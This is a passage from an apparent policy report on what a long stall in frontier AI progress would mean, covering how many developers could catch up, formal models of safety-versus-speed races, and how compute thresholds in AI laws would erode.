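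Limited inference compute is likely to remain a barrier for longer than the others. Training is a one-off cost, so a follower can wait for it to fall. But the compute that a country or company can devote to inference depends on how many chips it has that year, and when running a model gets cheaper, the leader can run more copies too. A stall would give many actors the same model but very unequal numbers of copies. That inequality matters for large-scale hacking, selling AI services and automated research, but much less for someone who wants one dangerous answer.

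### Data and training environments

Public text is available to almost everyone, but some of the most useful training material isn't. Post-training for agents relies on environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and software checks the results. Developers also learn from records of how people use their products. SpaceX, which owns xAI, bought the coding tool Cursor and used its data to train Grok 4.5. Korea's new programme sets aside 800 billion won, about a sixth of its public budget, for training data.

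Part of this barrier is already coming down. The team behind K2-Horizon published 21.6 terabytes of training data, along with its code for creating tasks, its training logs and intermediate versions of the models. In a long stall, these materials wouldn't go out of date, and other groups could add to them. But those groups couldn't recreate the private records of companies with hundreds of millions of users, so followers might match the old frontier on tests and remain behind on everyday work.

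### Know-how

The trouble at Meta, xAI and Google showed that money doesn't guarantee a leading model. Large runs fail in ways published papers seldom describe, and few people have experience fixing such failures. Meta responded by hiring them, with pay that *The Warring States Period* compares to that of star athletes. Other evidence suggests the barrier is lower. Motif managed with fewer than 30 people, and K2-Horizon's 135-page account of its methods will help later developers.

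But both aimed for a level that others had already passed. A lack of know-how probably delays followers by months or a few years when the target is fixed, and is a bigger obstacle to going beyond it.

### Who would pay?

Investors fund followers today because they expect the market to grow enormously. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Moonshot was worth more than $20 billion in May 2026 on annual revenue of a little over $200 million. The computing for one current frontier training run costs about $500 million, more than that revenue, so Moonshot could not have tried to reach the frontier without investors.

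A textbook model gives a rough idea of how many companies a stalled market could support. Suppose that customers spend *S* dollars a year on equally good models, and that each company has fixed costs of *F* dollars a year for research and training. If *N* companies compete by choosing how much capacity to offer, each earns *S*/*N*<sup>2</sup> before fixed costs. Companies enter until that only just covers *F*, so

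*N* = √(*S*/*F*).

With spending of $100 billion and fixed costs of $1 billion, there is room for ten companies. If fixed costs fall a hundredfold, there is room for a hundred. If spending also falls tenfold, the number drops to about 32. The number of companies is the square root of spending divided by fixed costs, so it rises much more slowly than training costs fall.

The assumption about competition is also generous. If companies undercut each other, the price of identical models falls to the cost of running them, and nobody recovers the cost of training. Freely released weights have the same effect on prices, since any hosting company can sell the same model. Few companies would then train a model at the old frontier, even if many could afford to. The exceptions would be states, and companies that profit from something other than selling models.

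The economist Steven Klepper found that the number of firms in many industries falls as the industry matures. The United States had about 270 car makers in 1909 and nine in 1941, although output had grown enormously. Klepper argued that firms compete at first by inventing better products, which small firms can do, and later by cutting production costs. A saving of $10 per car is worth a thousand times more to a firm that sells a thousand times more cars, so large firms do more cost-cutting research and new firms cannot match their prices.

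A stall would push AI towards the second phase. With no better model to sell, companies would compete on the cost of running their existing models, and the biggest sellers would gain most from each saving. Klepper's pattern therefore suggests fewer AI companies after a long stall. But an AI developer that has published its weights differs from a car maker, because its model stays in use after the company closes. The pattern therefore helps predict how many commercial developers would remain, but is of little use for predicting how many people would hold a frontier model.

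### Would developers still give models away?

Developers have repeatedly changed their minds about open weights, for varied reasons. Meta began publishing its Llama models in 2023, but in July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it opened because of risks from superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*). In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model, with outside access limited to a private preview for selected partners. That August, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg announced a return to open releases and argued that safety depends on spreading AI widely enough to prevent any one group from dominating. A commercial motive is also plausible. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, suggests that Meta wanted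 to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. When Meta published a version of Muse Spark in October, it kept its newer and stronger models closed.

Moonshot's first model was closed and attracted little interest, so the company published its later ones to get noticed. Publishing them also lets other companies run the models in their own data centres for customers Moonshot cannot serve. Epoch AI notes that Baidu, a Chinese search company, cited DeepSeek's success when it opened its models in 2025. Alibaba seemed to be moving towards closed models early in 2026, but in August it promised to release the weights of its largest model. The aim was to lower costs and reduce barriers for developers, according to Zhang (2026) in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*. Reflection's chief executive appeals to customers by arguing that nobody can own a model whose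 weights are closed, according to Constantin (2026) in *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2*.

Several companies have attached conditions to their weights. A company with revenue above $20 million a year needs an agreement with Moonshot before it can sell access to K3. Meta's licence has a similar rule, with a threshold of $20 million a month. These terms may bring in some money from law-abiding hosting companies, but they don't stop a criminal or a hostile government from using the files.

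A stall would change these incentives in both directions. Because weights would stay valuable for longer, the first developer to match the frontier would have good reason to keep its weights private and charge for access. Once several developers had equally good models, prices would fall and keeping weights private would be worth much less. Companies that earn their money elsewhere would have a motive to publish their weights throughout the stall. Nvidia is the clearest case. Kan and colleagues argue that it needs a wide range of AI developers so that its chip sales don't depend on two giant customers.

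It also takes only one release to spread a frontier model's capability. If each developer at the frontier has a 10% chance of publishing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three developers and 65% with ten. These decisions are probably not independent, because a government can influence all the companies in its country. In a July 2026 speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for openness but also for security and control. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance them. If Beijing restricted open weights, the supply of near-frontier open-weight models would shrink sharply, because Chinese developers publish most of them.

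### Chips, warplanes and nuclear weapons

Chip making is the most often cited example of a technology that becomes concentrated in a few companies. About 25 companies could make the most advanced chips in the early 2000s, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel can now. Each generation needed a more expensive factory, and each time some companies decided not to pay for one. AI today is a close parallel, but the parallel breaks down in a stall because a constantly moving frontier drove those companies out. When a target in chip making has stood still, others have reached it. China's SMIC was making chips of TSMC's 2018 generation by about 2022, despite export controls. Copied AI weights also run on any suitable hardware, whereas a copied chip design is useless without a factory.

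In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that modern weapons have become too complex to imitate easily, even with stolen plans. Before the First World War, Germany put its own version of Britain's revolutionary battleship *Dreadnought* into service in under three years. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service about 12 years after the American F-22, and Gilli and Gilli think it is still inferior. Much of the knowledge needed to build such an aircraft exists only in the experience of engineers and suppliers.

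This partly fits the training of AI models, since a model's weights don't reveal how its developer made it. But AI followers have been months behind rather than a decade, and someone who steals or downloads a model gets a finished product that works at once, which has no equivalent for fighter jets. The comparison is stronger for the next advance after a stall, because nobody could copy it until someone had made it.

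Not every country that could acquire a technology will do so, as the spread of nuclear weapons shows. In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. By the end of that decade about seven countries had built or tested a bomb, and today nine have them. Many others had the money and the engineers but chose not to build a bomb, or gave up under pressure. AI could follow a similar pattern if most governments were content to rent or download models. Restraint is less likely with AI, though, because nuclear weapons have no commercial use and require uranium or plutonium, which is difficult to produce and to hide. AI models have many uses, and some governments now fear losing access to foreign ones. Kan and colleagues mention a temporary American ban on Anthropic's Fable 5 as one reason for countries to train their own.

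### Which stalls crowd the field?

The field would become most crowded if more compute stopped improving models but investors kept funding developers. The ten or so large developers could then reach similar capability within a year or two, along with a few states, and groups the size of Motif would follow later if costs kept falling. Once several actors had frontier models, one of them would probably publish its weights. If the stall lasted a decade, the number of companies still training models would probably fall again, for the reasons Klepper gives, but the published weights would remain available.

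Flat spending would spread frontier capability less than a stalled frontier would, because the leaders would still improve. More actors would pass any fixed level of capability, but few would reach the frontier.

If a law causes the stall, how far frontier capability spreads depends on who has to obey it. A rule that binds only the leading American companies would let Chinese developers and other states catch up and then overtake them. Under a worldwide limit on the size of training runs, many developers would reach the limit and stay there. If the rule also banned publishing weights, only those who could pay for a run of that size would reach the frontier.

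A funding collapse would quickly reduce the number of developers. Moonshot, Reflection and similar companies depend on investors, and OpenAI and Anthropic would also have to cut back. Google and Meta could continue with profits from their other businesses, and governments could continue with tax revenue. Anyone could still run the models already published, so the number of users might hardly fall even if only a handful of developers remained. Cheap second-hand chips could later bring some developers back, especially states, which can buy when private investors will not.

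## Do more developers at equal capability take more risk?

If progress resumed after a long stall, perhaps a dozen developers would start from roughly the same level. In most formal models of technology races, each developer would then take less care, or move faster, than it would with fewer rivals or a comfortable lead. But in several of these models, the closeness of the rivals matters more than their number, and the first few rivals account for most of the added risk.

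### Close rivals cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that much later work builds on. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

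A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Losing the race is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1, and the team does not care who wins when *e* is 0.

Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities, as AI developers roughly do from public benchmarks, and let Δ be the leader's advantage over the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It will do so if *s* − Δ, the chance that its own system would work, is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, its expected payoff if the leader wins. This is true when *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, the highest level of safety that does not give the runner-up a reason to overtake it. The smaller the leader's advantage, the fewer precautions it takes, and with almost no advantage it takes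 almost none.

With *n* teams, the average gap between the best two is μ/(*n* + 1). As long as μ is no larger than *e*, the probability of disaster is

*P* = 1 − μ / (*e*(*n* + 1)).

With an enmity of 1 and a spread of 0.5, the risk is 83% for two teams and 92% for five. The table gives some other values at the same enmity.

| Capability spread μ | Two teams | Five teams | Twelve teams |
|---|---|---|---|
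| 1 | 67% | 83% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 92% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 98% | 99% |

A stall would raise the risk mainly by narrowing the spread in capability between teams. In the model, two teams with a spread of 0.1 run the same risk as 14 teams with a spread of 0.5. The few companies at the front today are already only months apart, which weakens the contrast between a crowded field and a concentrated race. If the model is right, a race among these companies is already very dangerous, and a race among a dozen equal rivals would be only somewhat worse.

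The percentages have no value as forecasts because they depend on the spread μ, which compares differences in capability with the speed a team gains by dropping all its precautions. Nobody has measured that gain. If safety work slowed developers only slightly, μ could be large even among those with nearly equal capability, and they would all be careful.

More teams can lower the risk in one case, when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A capable team then expects to win anyway and takes precautions, so the danger comes from weak teams that gamble. If the spread in capability is wide enough, adding teams makes a weak winner less likely. With an enmity of 0.5 and a spread of 5, Armstrong and colleagues' formula for this case gives a risk of 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. At spreads below about 3.8, five teams are more dangerous than two. A stall narrows the spread,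 so this exception is unlikely to help.

### When the better team can lose

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, so even a tiny cut in safety can decide the race. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, therefore let the weaker side win sometimes. There are two states in their model, and if *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

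exp(*mk*<sub>1</sub>) / (exp(*mk*<sub>1</sub>) + exp(*mk*<sub>2</sub>)).

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is zero, the winner is random, and as *m* grows, the model approaches the earlier one.

If the two states are equally capable and know it, each chooses a safety level of 2/(*em*), capped at 1. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider only two states, but the same calculation for *n* equally capable developers gives *n*/(*em*(*n* − 1)). The risks at an enmity of 1 are as follows.

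| Decisiveness *m* | Chance that a reckless team beats an equally capable, fully careful one | Risk, two teams | Risk, five teams | Risk, twelve teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 88% | 0% | 38% | 45% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 67% | 79% | 82% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 90% | 94% | 95% |

Even a dozen equal rivals stay careful if recklessness gives only a modest advantage, while two are enough for a disaster if it practically guarantees victory. The number of developers matters most between these extremes, though each additional developer matters less than the last. However many rivals join, safety never falls below half its level with two teams, and most of the fall happens by the fifth team. The industry already has about ten large developers, so by this calculation a stall that doubled their number would change each one's behaviour only slightly.

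Decisiveness could change after a stall. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low when a technology is new and nobody knows what will work, and high when the next step improves on something familiar. In their example, the atomic bomb, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons in 1939 and 1940, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long the remaining work would take, and it greatly increased funding. A restart that begins with an unfamiliar idea might therefore be fairly calm at first, while one that runs a proven method on more chips would be more decisive and more dangerous.

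Armstrong and colleagues had also concluded that the more teams know about each other, the greater the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues reply that rivals compete harder when they learn they are close, but ease off when they learn they are far apart. On balance, public knowledge makes a race safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive, with *m* above about 6 in their main example. In a summary of the work, they add that this fits how AI laboratories were behaving at the time, publishing capability results while still investing in safety.

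After a stall, though, most developers would learn that their rivals were close, which is the discovery that raises risk. The space race shows how strong that reaction can be. President Eisenhower had given the speed of the American satellite programme a low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States then made its delayed programme a priority and had a satellite in orbit by January.

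An actor that had stayed out of the race may also join it once it catches up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states, a state that is behind does not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader, provided that it is not very capable or the two are only moderately hostile. A stall would let it catch up. But between bitter enemies, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of that work, a larger gap makes the race more dangerous. Equal capability might therefore reduce the risk between two hostile powers but raise it among ordinary commercial rivals.

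In modelled races where the loser's system can also cause a disaster, for example during a test, each side gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. At an enmity of 1, when neither side knows how capable it is, safety halves if the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's. Many developers, each testing dangerous systems, would have the same problem.

### Racing at an expected loss

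In the models so far, each new team brings its own abilities. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead splits the same total resources among more firms. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. With more firms, resources shift from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

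The model also has a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though they can no longer expect to gain from achieving AGI. Dziuda explained in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Tan's *The Suicide Region* uses a related model, treating the rush by the United States and China to invest in AI as a contest to move first in which failure could be a global catastrophe.

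The critical size matters because a stall adds developers, while cheaper chips and methods give each of them more resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI forward, but that their effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. Below the critical size, extra resources can lower the risk because a firm can spend more on safety without giving up speed, but above it they raise the risk. Cheaper computing during a stall could therefore reduce or increase the risk, depending on whether the field stayed small.

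The effect on risk also depends on who the extra developer is. In this model, a government project that put safety ahead of speed could lower the risk, partly because private firms would respond by being more cautious.

### Choosing speed instead of safety

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the effect of adding laboratories. His model covers the period from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 5% of its compute for safety research, chooses how much to use for making its AI more capable, and serves customers with the rest. The labs are identical, so in equilibrium their AIs are equally capable, as they would be after a stall.

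Going more slowly gives safety research more time. In Gan's main scenario, this lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A lab will accept one more month of delay only if the delay lowers the hazard by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate, or the share of value lost by waiting a month. The sensitivity κ measures how much an earlier finish improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and π is that prize's share of the industry's total value. If all the labs had to move at the same speed, they would accept the delay for a reduction of just *r*.

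Both terms grow with the number of labs, but for different reasons. A lab that slows down alone bears the full loss from waiting but removes only one *N*th of the hazard that a delay by everyone would remove, which turns *r* into *Nr*. It also gives its rivals a better chance at the prize, and more labs means more rivals who could win it.

| | Hazard reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
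|---|---|---|---|---|
| One common speed for all labs | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

A fifth lab changes nothing, because four labs already spend everything they can on capability research.

Gan himself says these figures illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates of real risk. Two of his assumptions, the 75% and the 18 months, come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He also assumed that three racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research, and set κ to make that true. The 53% and 81% outputs depend on these assumptions. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common speed lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. How much a head start counts in the market matters as much as the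 number of labs. If it counts for half as much, three labs run a risk of 49%, less than the 53% for two labs in the main scenario.

The table's results also depend on how the labs' hazards combine. Gan first assumes that the total hazard at a given speed is the same however many labs there are, so an extra lab raises the risk only by changing how fast everyone goes. He then assumes instead that every lab brings a fixed hazard of its own. In that case, each lab needs a hazard reduction of about 7.5% to accept a month's delay when there are two labs, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. Beyond three labs, each one can become slightly more patient because its chance of winning the prize shrinks. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs, because more systems could go wrong, so adding labs can increase the danger even if none of them behaves worse.

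In this model, extra safety work only partly reduces the risk. When Gan raises the share of compute each lab uses for safety from 5% to 25%, three racing labs respond by raising their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. Restraint by a single lab helps less. If one of the three slows to the best common speed, the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%, but the risk is still 57%.

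### Sharing the findings or the prize

Gan finds that complete openness removes the incentive to race. If every lab immediately publishes all its findings about capability, the labs share a single frontier and none can get ahead, so the prize no longer rewards speed. A lab that does less research also slows everyone's progress and lowers everyone's hazard in the same proportion, so it no longer bears the burden of a delay that mostly benefits others. The reduction a lab needs to accept a month's delay falls to *r*, as with a common speed, regardless of the number of labs.

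In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, equal capability is dangerous because a developer can pull ahead by sacrificing a little safety. If nothing a developer does during a stall can put it ahead, it has no reason to make that sacrifice.

Actual openness falls well short of this. Gan notes that a delay before publication gives the publisher a head start, that private research restores the incentive to rush, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals, which his model leaves out. Today's open-weight releases have the same problems, and often come without the data and methods behind the model. A stall might bring practice somewhat closer to the ideal as old secrets leaked. But sharing would matter most when a lab first found a way past the old frontier, and that lab would have a strong reason to keep its method secret.

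Firms could also agree to share the profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* uses a race model to study promises to give away part of any enormous profit. When no firm is clearly ahead, such a promise can in theory produce complete safety and still leave every firm better off on average. Equality helps because a firm that has no idea whether it will win gives up little by agreeing to share. In the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, sharing works like a reduction in enmity, *e*. For five teams with a spread of 0.5, cutting *e* from 1 to 0.1 lowers the risk from 92% to 39%. The firms must still trust each other to pay.

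### Rivals who can see each other stop

In Gan's model, as in that of Armstrong and colleagues, developers choose once and cannot react to each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and decide at every moment whether to stop for good. Advancing raises a firm's profits but risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Stopping removes any further risk, and the firms keep earning from what they have already built.

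A firm whose rival has stopped gains from continuing alone as long as the percentage growth in its profits exceeds the risk of disaster over the same period. If another month of progress would raise profits by 3%, the firm continues when the risk for that month is 1% and stops when it is 4%. Fudenberg and Koh show that when firms see each other's decisions immediately, and each knows that the other is rational, neither goes beyond the point where profit growth and risk are equal. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and will then want to stop too.

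The argument extends to any number of firms. The last firm still running would want to stop, so the one before it can safely stop, and so on back to the first. Competition pushes the technology further than a single firm would take it, but the difference is small in several of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, so by this reasoning having many firms need not lead to disaster.

But this result depends on firms seeing and trusting their rivals. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, then in some equilibria both race until disaster is certain. If each thinks the other is too likely never to stop, this happens in every equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh work out these cases only for two firms. With a dozen, the reasoning has a dozen steps, and each developer must watch and trust eleven others, any one of which might refuse to stop.

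### The stall and the restart

Almost all these models describe a race with a large prize for the first to reach the finish line. During a stall, nobody can see a finish line, so the models are more informative about the period when scaling restarts than about the stall itself.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) compares races with near and distant finishes. Teams advance step by step towards a prize worth 10,000 and earn a total of 4 from their products at each step. Safe teams pay a small cost and move at normal speed. Unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. If the finish is 100 steps away, the prize is worth 100 per step, so speed matters most. If it is a million steps away, the prize is worth only 0.01 per step, so teams earn far more from their products. In the main example, with a 60% risk of setback, unsafe teams take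 over when the finish is near, and safe teams take over when it is far away.

A crowded field might therefore look reassuring for years, because developers would depend on existing customers, have much to lose from an accident, and see little benefit in hurrying. But they could behave quite differently within weeks of somebody showing that the frontier can move again. Even without proof, beliefs about how close the end of the race is could have a similar effect.

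Once the finish is near, the number of teams matters. If every team is unsafe, they reach the prize *s* times as fast but lose it with probability *p*, so as a group they do worse than safe teams if *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*s*. With *s* = 1.5, this means any risk above 33%. But in a race between two teams, safe behaviour prevails only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, nearly all teams are unsafe, though all would be better off if all were safe. Han and colleagues found that this range widens as teams join, because it becomes more likely that at least one of them skips safety precautions and wins the prize. Extending their calculation to five teams moves the upper limit from 78% to about 94%.

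None of these models includes a long pause in which developers could prepare. If safety research continued during a stall, the restart could begin from a safer position than today's race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms and a capability threshold below which development is safe. Safety research raises this threshold over time. When the firms are equally capable, both pause if they are slightly above the threshold and race if they are far above it. A stall that let safety research catch up could therefore leave developers close enough to the threshold that pausing makes sense. But with one simple form of the hazard, racing remains a possible outcome even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

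The models also take the number of serious competitors as given. A developer that has matched the old frontier but can't afford the next step does not count as one of the *n* teams, so after a stall, the developers at equal capability could far outnumber those competing in the race that follows.

### Experiments with people and language models

Companies rarely reveal how they trade safety for speed, so researchers use simplified games to study it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed races among 338 people recruited online, who played a version of Han's game in pairs. In each round, both players simultaneously chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds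 and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, but a winner who had played unsafe could lose everything. The probability of this loss rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The preregistered predictions failed. People chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions, players who were level with their rival and had just played safe had nearly double the odds of choosing unsafe development if the rival had made an unsafe move.

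The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often, but in the fullest analysis the link was statistically significant in only one of two versions, and it tended to reverse for players who had just made an unsafe choice. If the effect is real, it would matter a great deal in a crowded field, where a single breakthrough puts one developer ahead and all the others behind. But Fernández Domingos and Han never varied the number of players. A setback in their game also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment does not test how people behave when one player's recklessness can ruin everyone.

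*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of players, but the players were language models. The study ran the same game with seven models in groups of two to five. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with group size, and the pattern differed between models. The result is weak evidence against the race theories, because models that could recite the rules often lost track of the state of the race, and presenting the same game differently could change their choices.

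## Can laws and treaties hold when many actors can build the same system?

A rule that bound every developer could remove much of the pressure to cut back on safety in a race. But most current rules apply to developers based on size, measured by the compute used to train a model or the developer's revenue. In a long stall, small developers could gradually build systems that only large ones could build before, so both measures would become less reliable for identifying dangerous systems.

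### Rules for a few large companies

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against attackers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that a developer can try to show that a model above the threshold is harmless, and that the Commission can designate a smaller one because of, for example, how many people use it. But Caputo thinks that regulators have in practice relied on knowing who the few leaders are. Officials can judge each new OpenAI model individually, but they would struggle to do that for dozens of companies.

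California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets a higher compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and adds a revenue threshold. The law's text, in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires any developer above the compute threshold to publish basic facts about its models and report serious safety incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Moonshot, which earned less than half that in the year to May 2026, would be exempt from these extra requirements, as would nearly every start-up that might catch up during a stall.

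The legislature included the exemption to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged in the same law that such companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation. According to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, the bill was narrowed as it moved through the legislature. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed a proposed power for the attorney general to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes every year from 2027, which will take effect only if the legislature passes them.

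The version of New York's RAISE Act that lawmakers passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million of compute. It also covered models distilled from them at a compute cost of more than $5 million, which would have included some followers' models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law, with the same compute threshold and a $500 million revenue test.

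Two voluntary agreements from the autumn of 2026 also centre on established companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed one of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord is one page long and asks for "four layers of controls and auditing", with checks by outsiders and supervision by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Gan notes that it has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. In his model, the audits can reduce risk by improving safety work, but they do not slow the race.

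The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signatories:

- Countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- Companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia and Domyn.
- Civil society groups: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri.

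The AI firms that signed Macron's Paris Call promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public store of evaluation results in a standard format, and compliance with national authorities' safety standards. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the Call is too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). The Call sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk.

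Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents. Of the ten large developers that an investor counted in mid-2026, all six outside China signed at least one, and the four Chinese companies signed neither. Reflection, Motif and the university in Abu Dhabi that built K2-Horizon also signed neither. The developers most likely to catch up in a stall have so far promised nothing under either document, though other parties can still join the Paris Call.

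### How a stall erodes a compute limit

Suppose the frontier stops at a model that took 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to train, and that this model has a dangerous capability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. At first, training such a model takes far more compute than any legal threshold. The capability stays equally dangerous, but the compute needed to produce it falls as algorithms improve. At some point that amount drops below the thresholds, and a developer can legally train an equally dangerous model without telling anyone.

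The table assumes that algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year and hardware 1.49-fold. It also assumes that chips run at 40% of their peak speed and cost $3 an hour at the start. The number of chips is for a 90-day run on Nvidia H100s, which are already widely used.

| Years into the stall | Compute needed (FLOP) | Cost of the run | H100s needed | Above the California and New York line? | Above the EU line? |
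|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>27</sup> | $2.1 billion | 325,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 3.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | $500 million | 116,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | $29 million | 15,000 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | $1.7 million | 1,900 | No | No |

The compute needed to train the model falls below the American threshold after 2.2 years and below the European one after 4.5. If algorithms improve only 1.31-fold a year, the rate estimated for small training runs, training the model still takes 2.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP after five years, which is above both thresholds.

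Something like this may already have happened at a lower level of capability. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, but Epoch AI's estimates put GPT-5's training compute well above the EU's threshold and V4 Pro's just below it. The estimates are too rough to determine V4 Pro's legal status, and the Commission could still classify the model using other criteria.

Cheaper hardware, by contrast, lets more people afford to train a model with a given amount of compute but, as Heim and Koessler point out, doesn't change how dangerous that model is. At the prices assumed in the table, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP costs about $21 million today and would cost about $2.9 million after five years. Better algorithms therefore let dangerous models fall below a fixed compute threshold, while cheaper chips bring more developers above it, many of them with models that by then pose no special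 danger.

Regulators could lower the compute threshold as algorithms improve, but they would then have to supervise far more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models would exceed various thresholds. It projects the total compute available for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year, and assumes that 30–40% of it trains released models. It then divides that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The forecast ranges are 90% intervals.

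| Training compute above | End of 2024 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 23 (18–27) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 0 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

In the central forecasts for 2026, lowering the threshold from 10<sup>27</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP raises the number of models above it from 2 to 77. Even the lower threshold would miss the dangerous model in year five of the example. The forecasts count models, and one company may have several, so the number of companies may be smaller. But the forecasts are based on a database of notable models that omits many small ones, so the undercount gets worse as the threshold falls. When Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, every count fell inside their intervals, though some fell near the edge.

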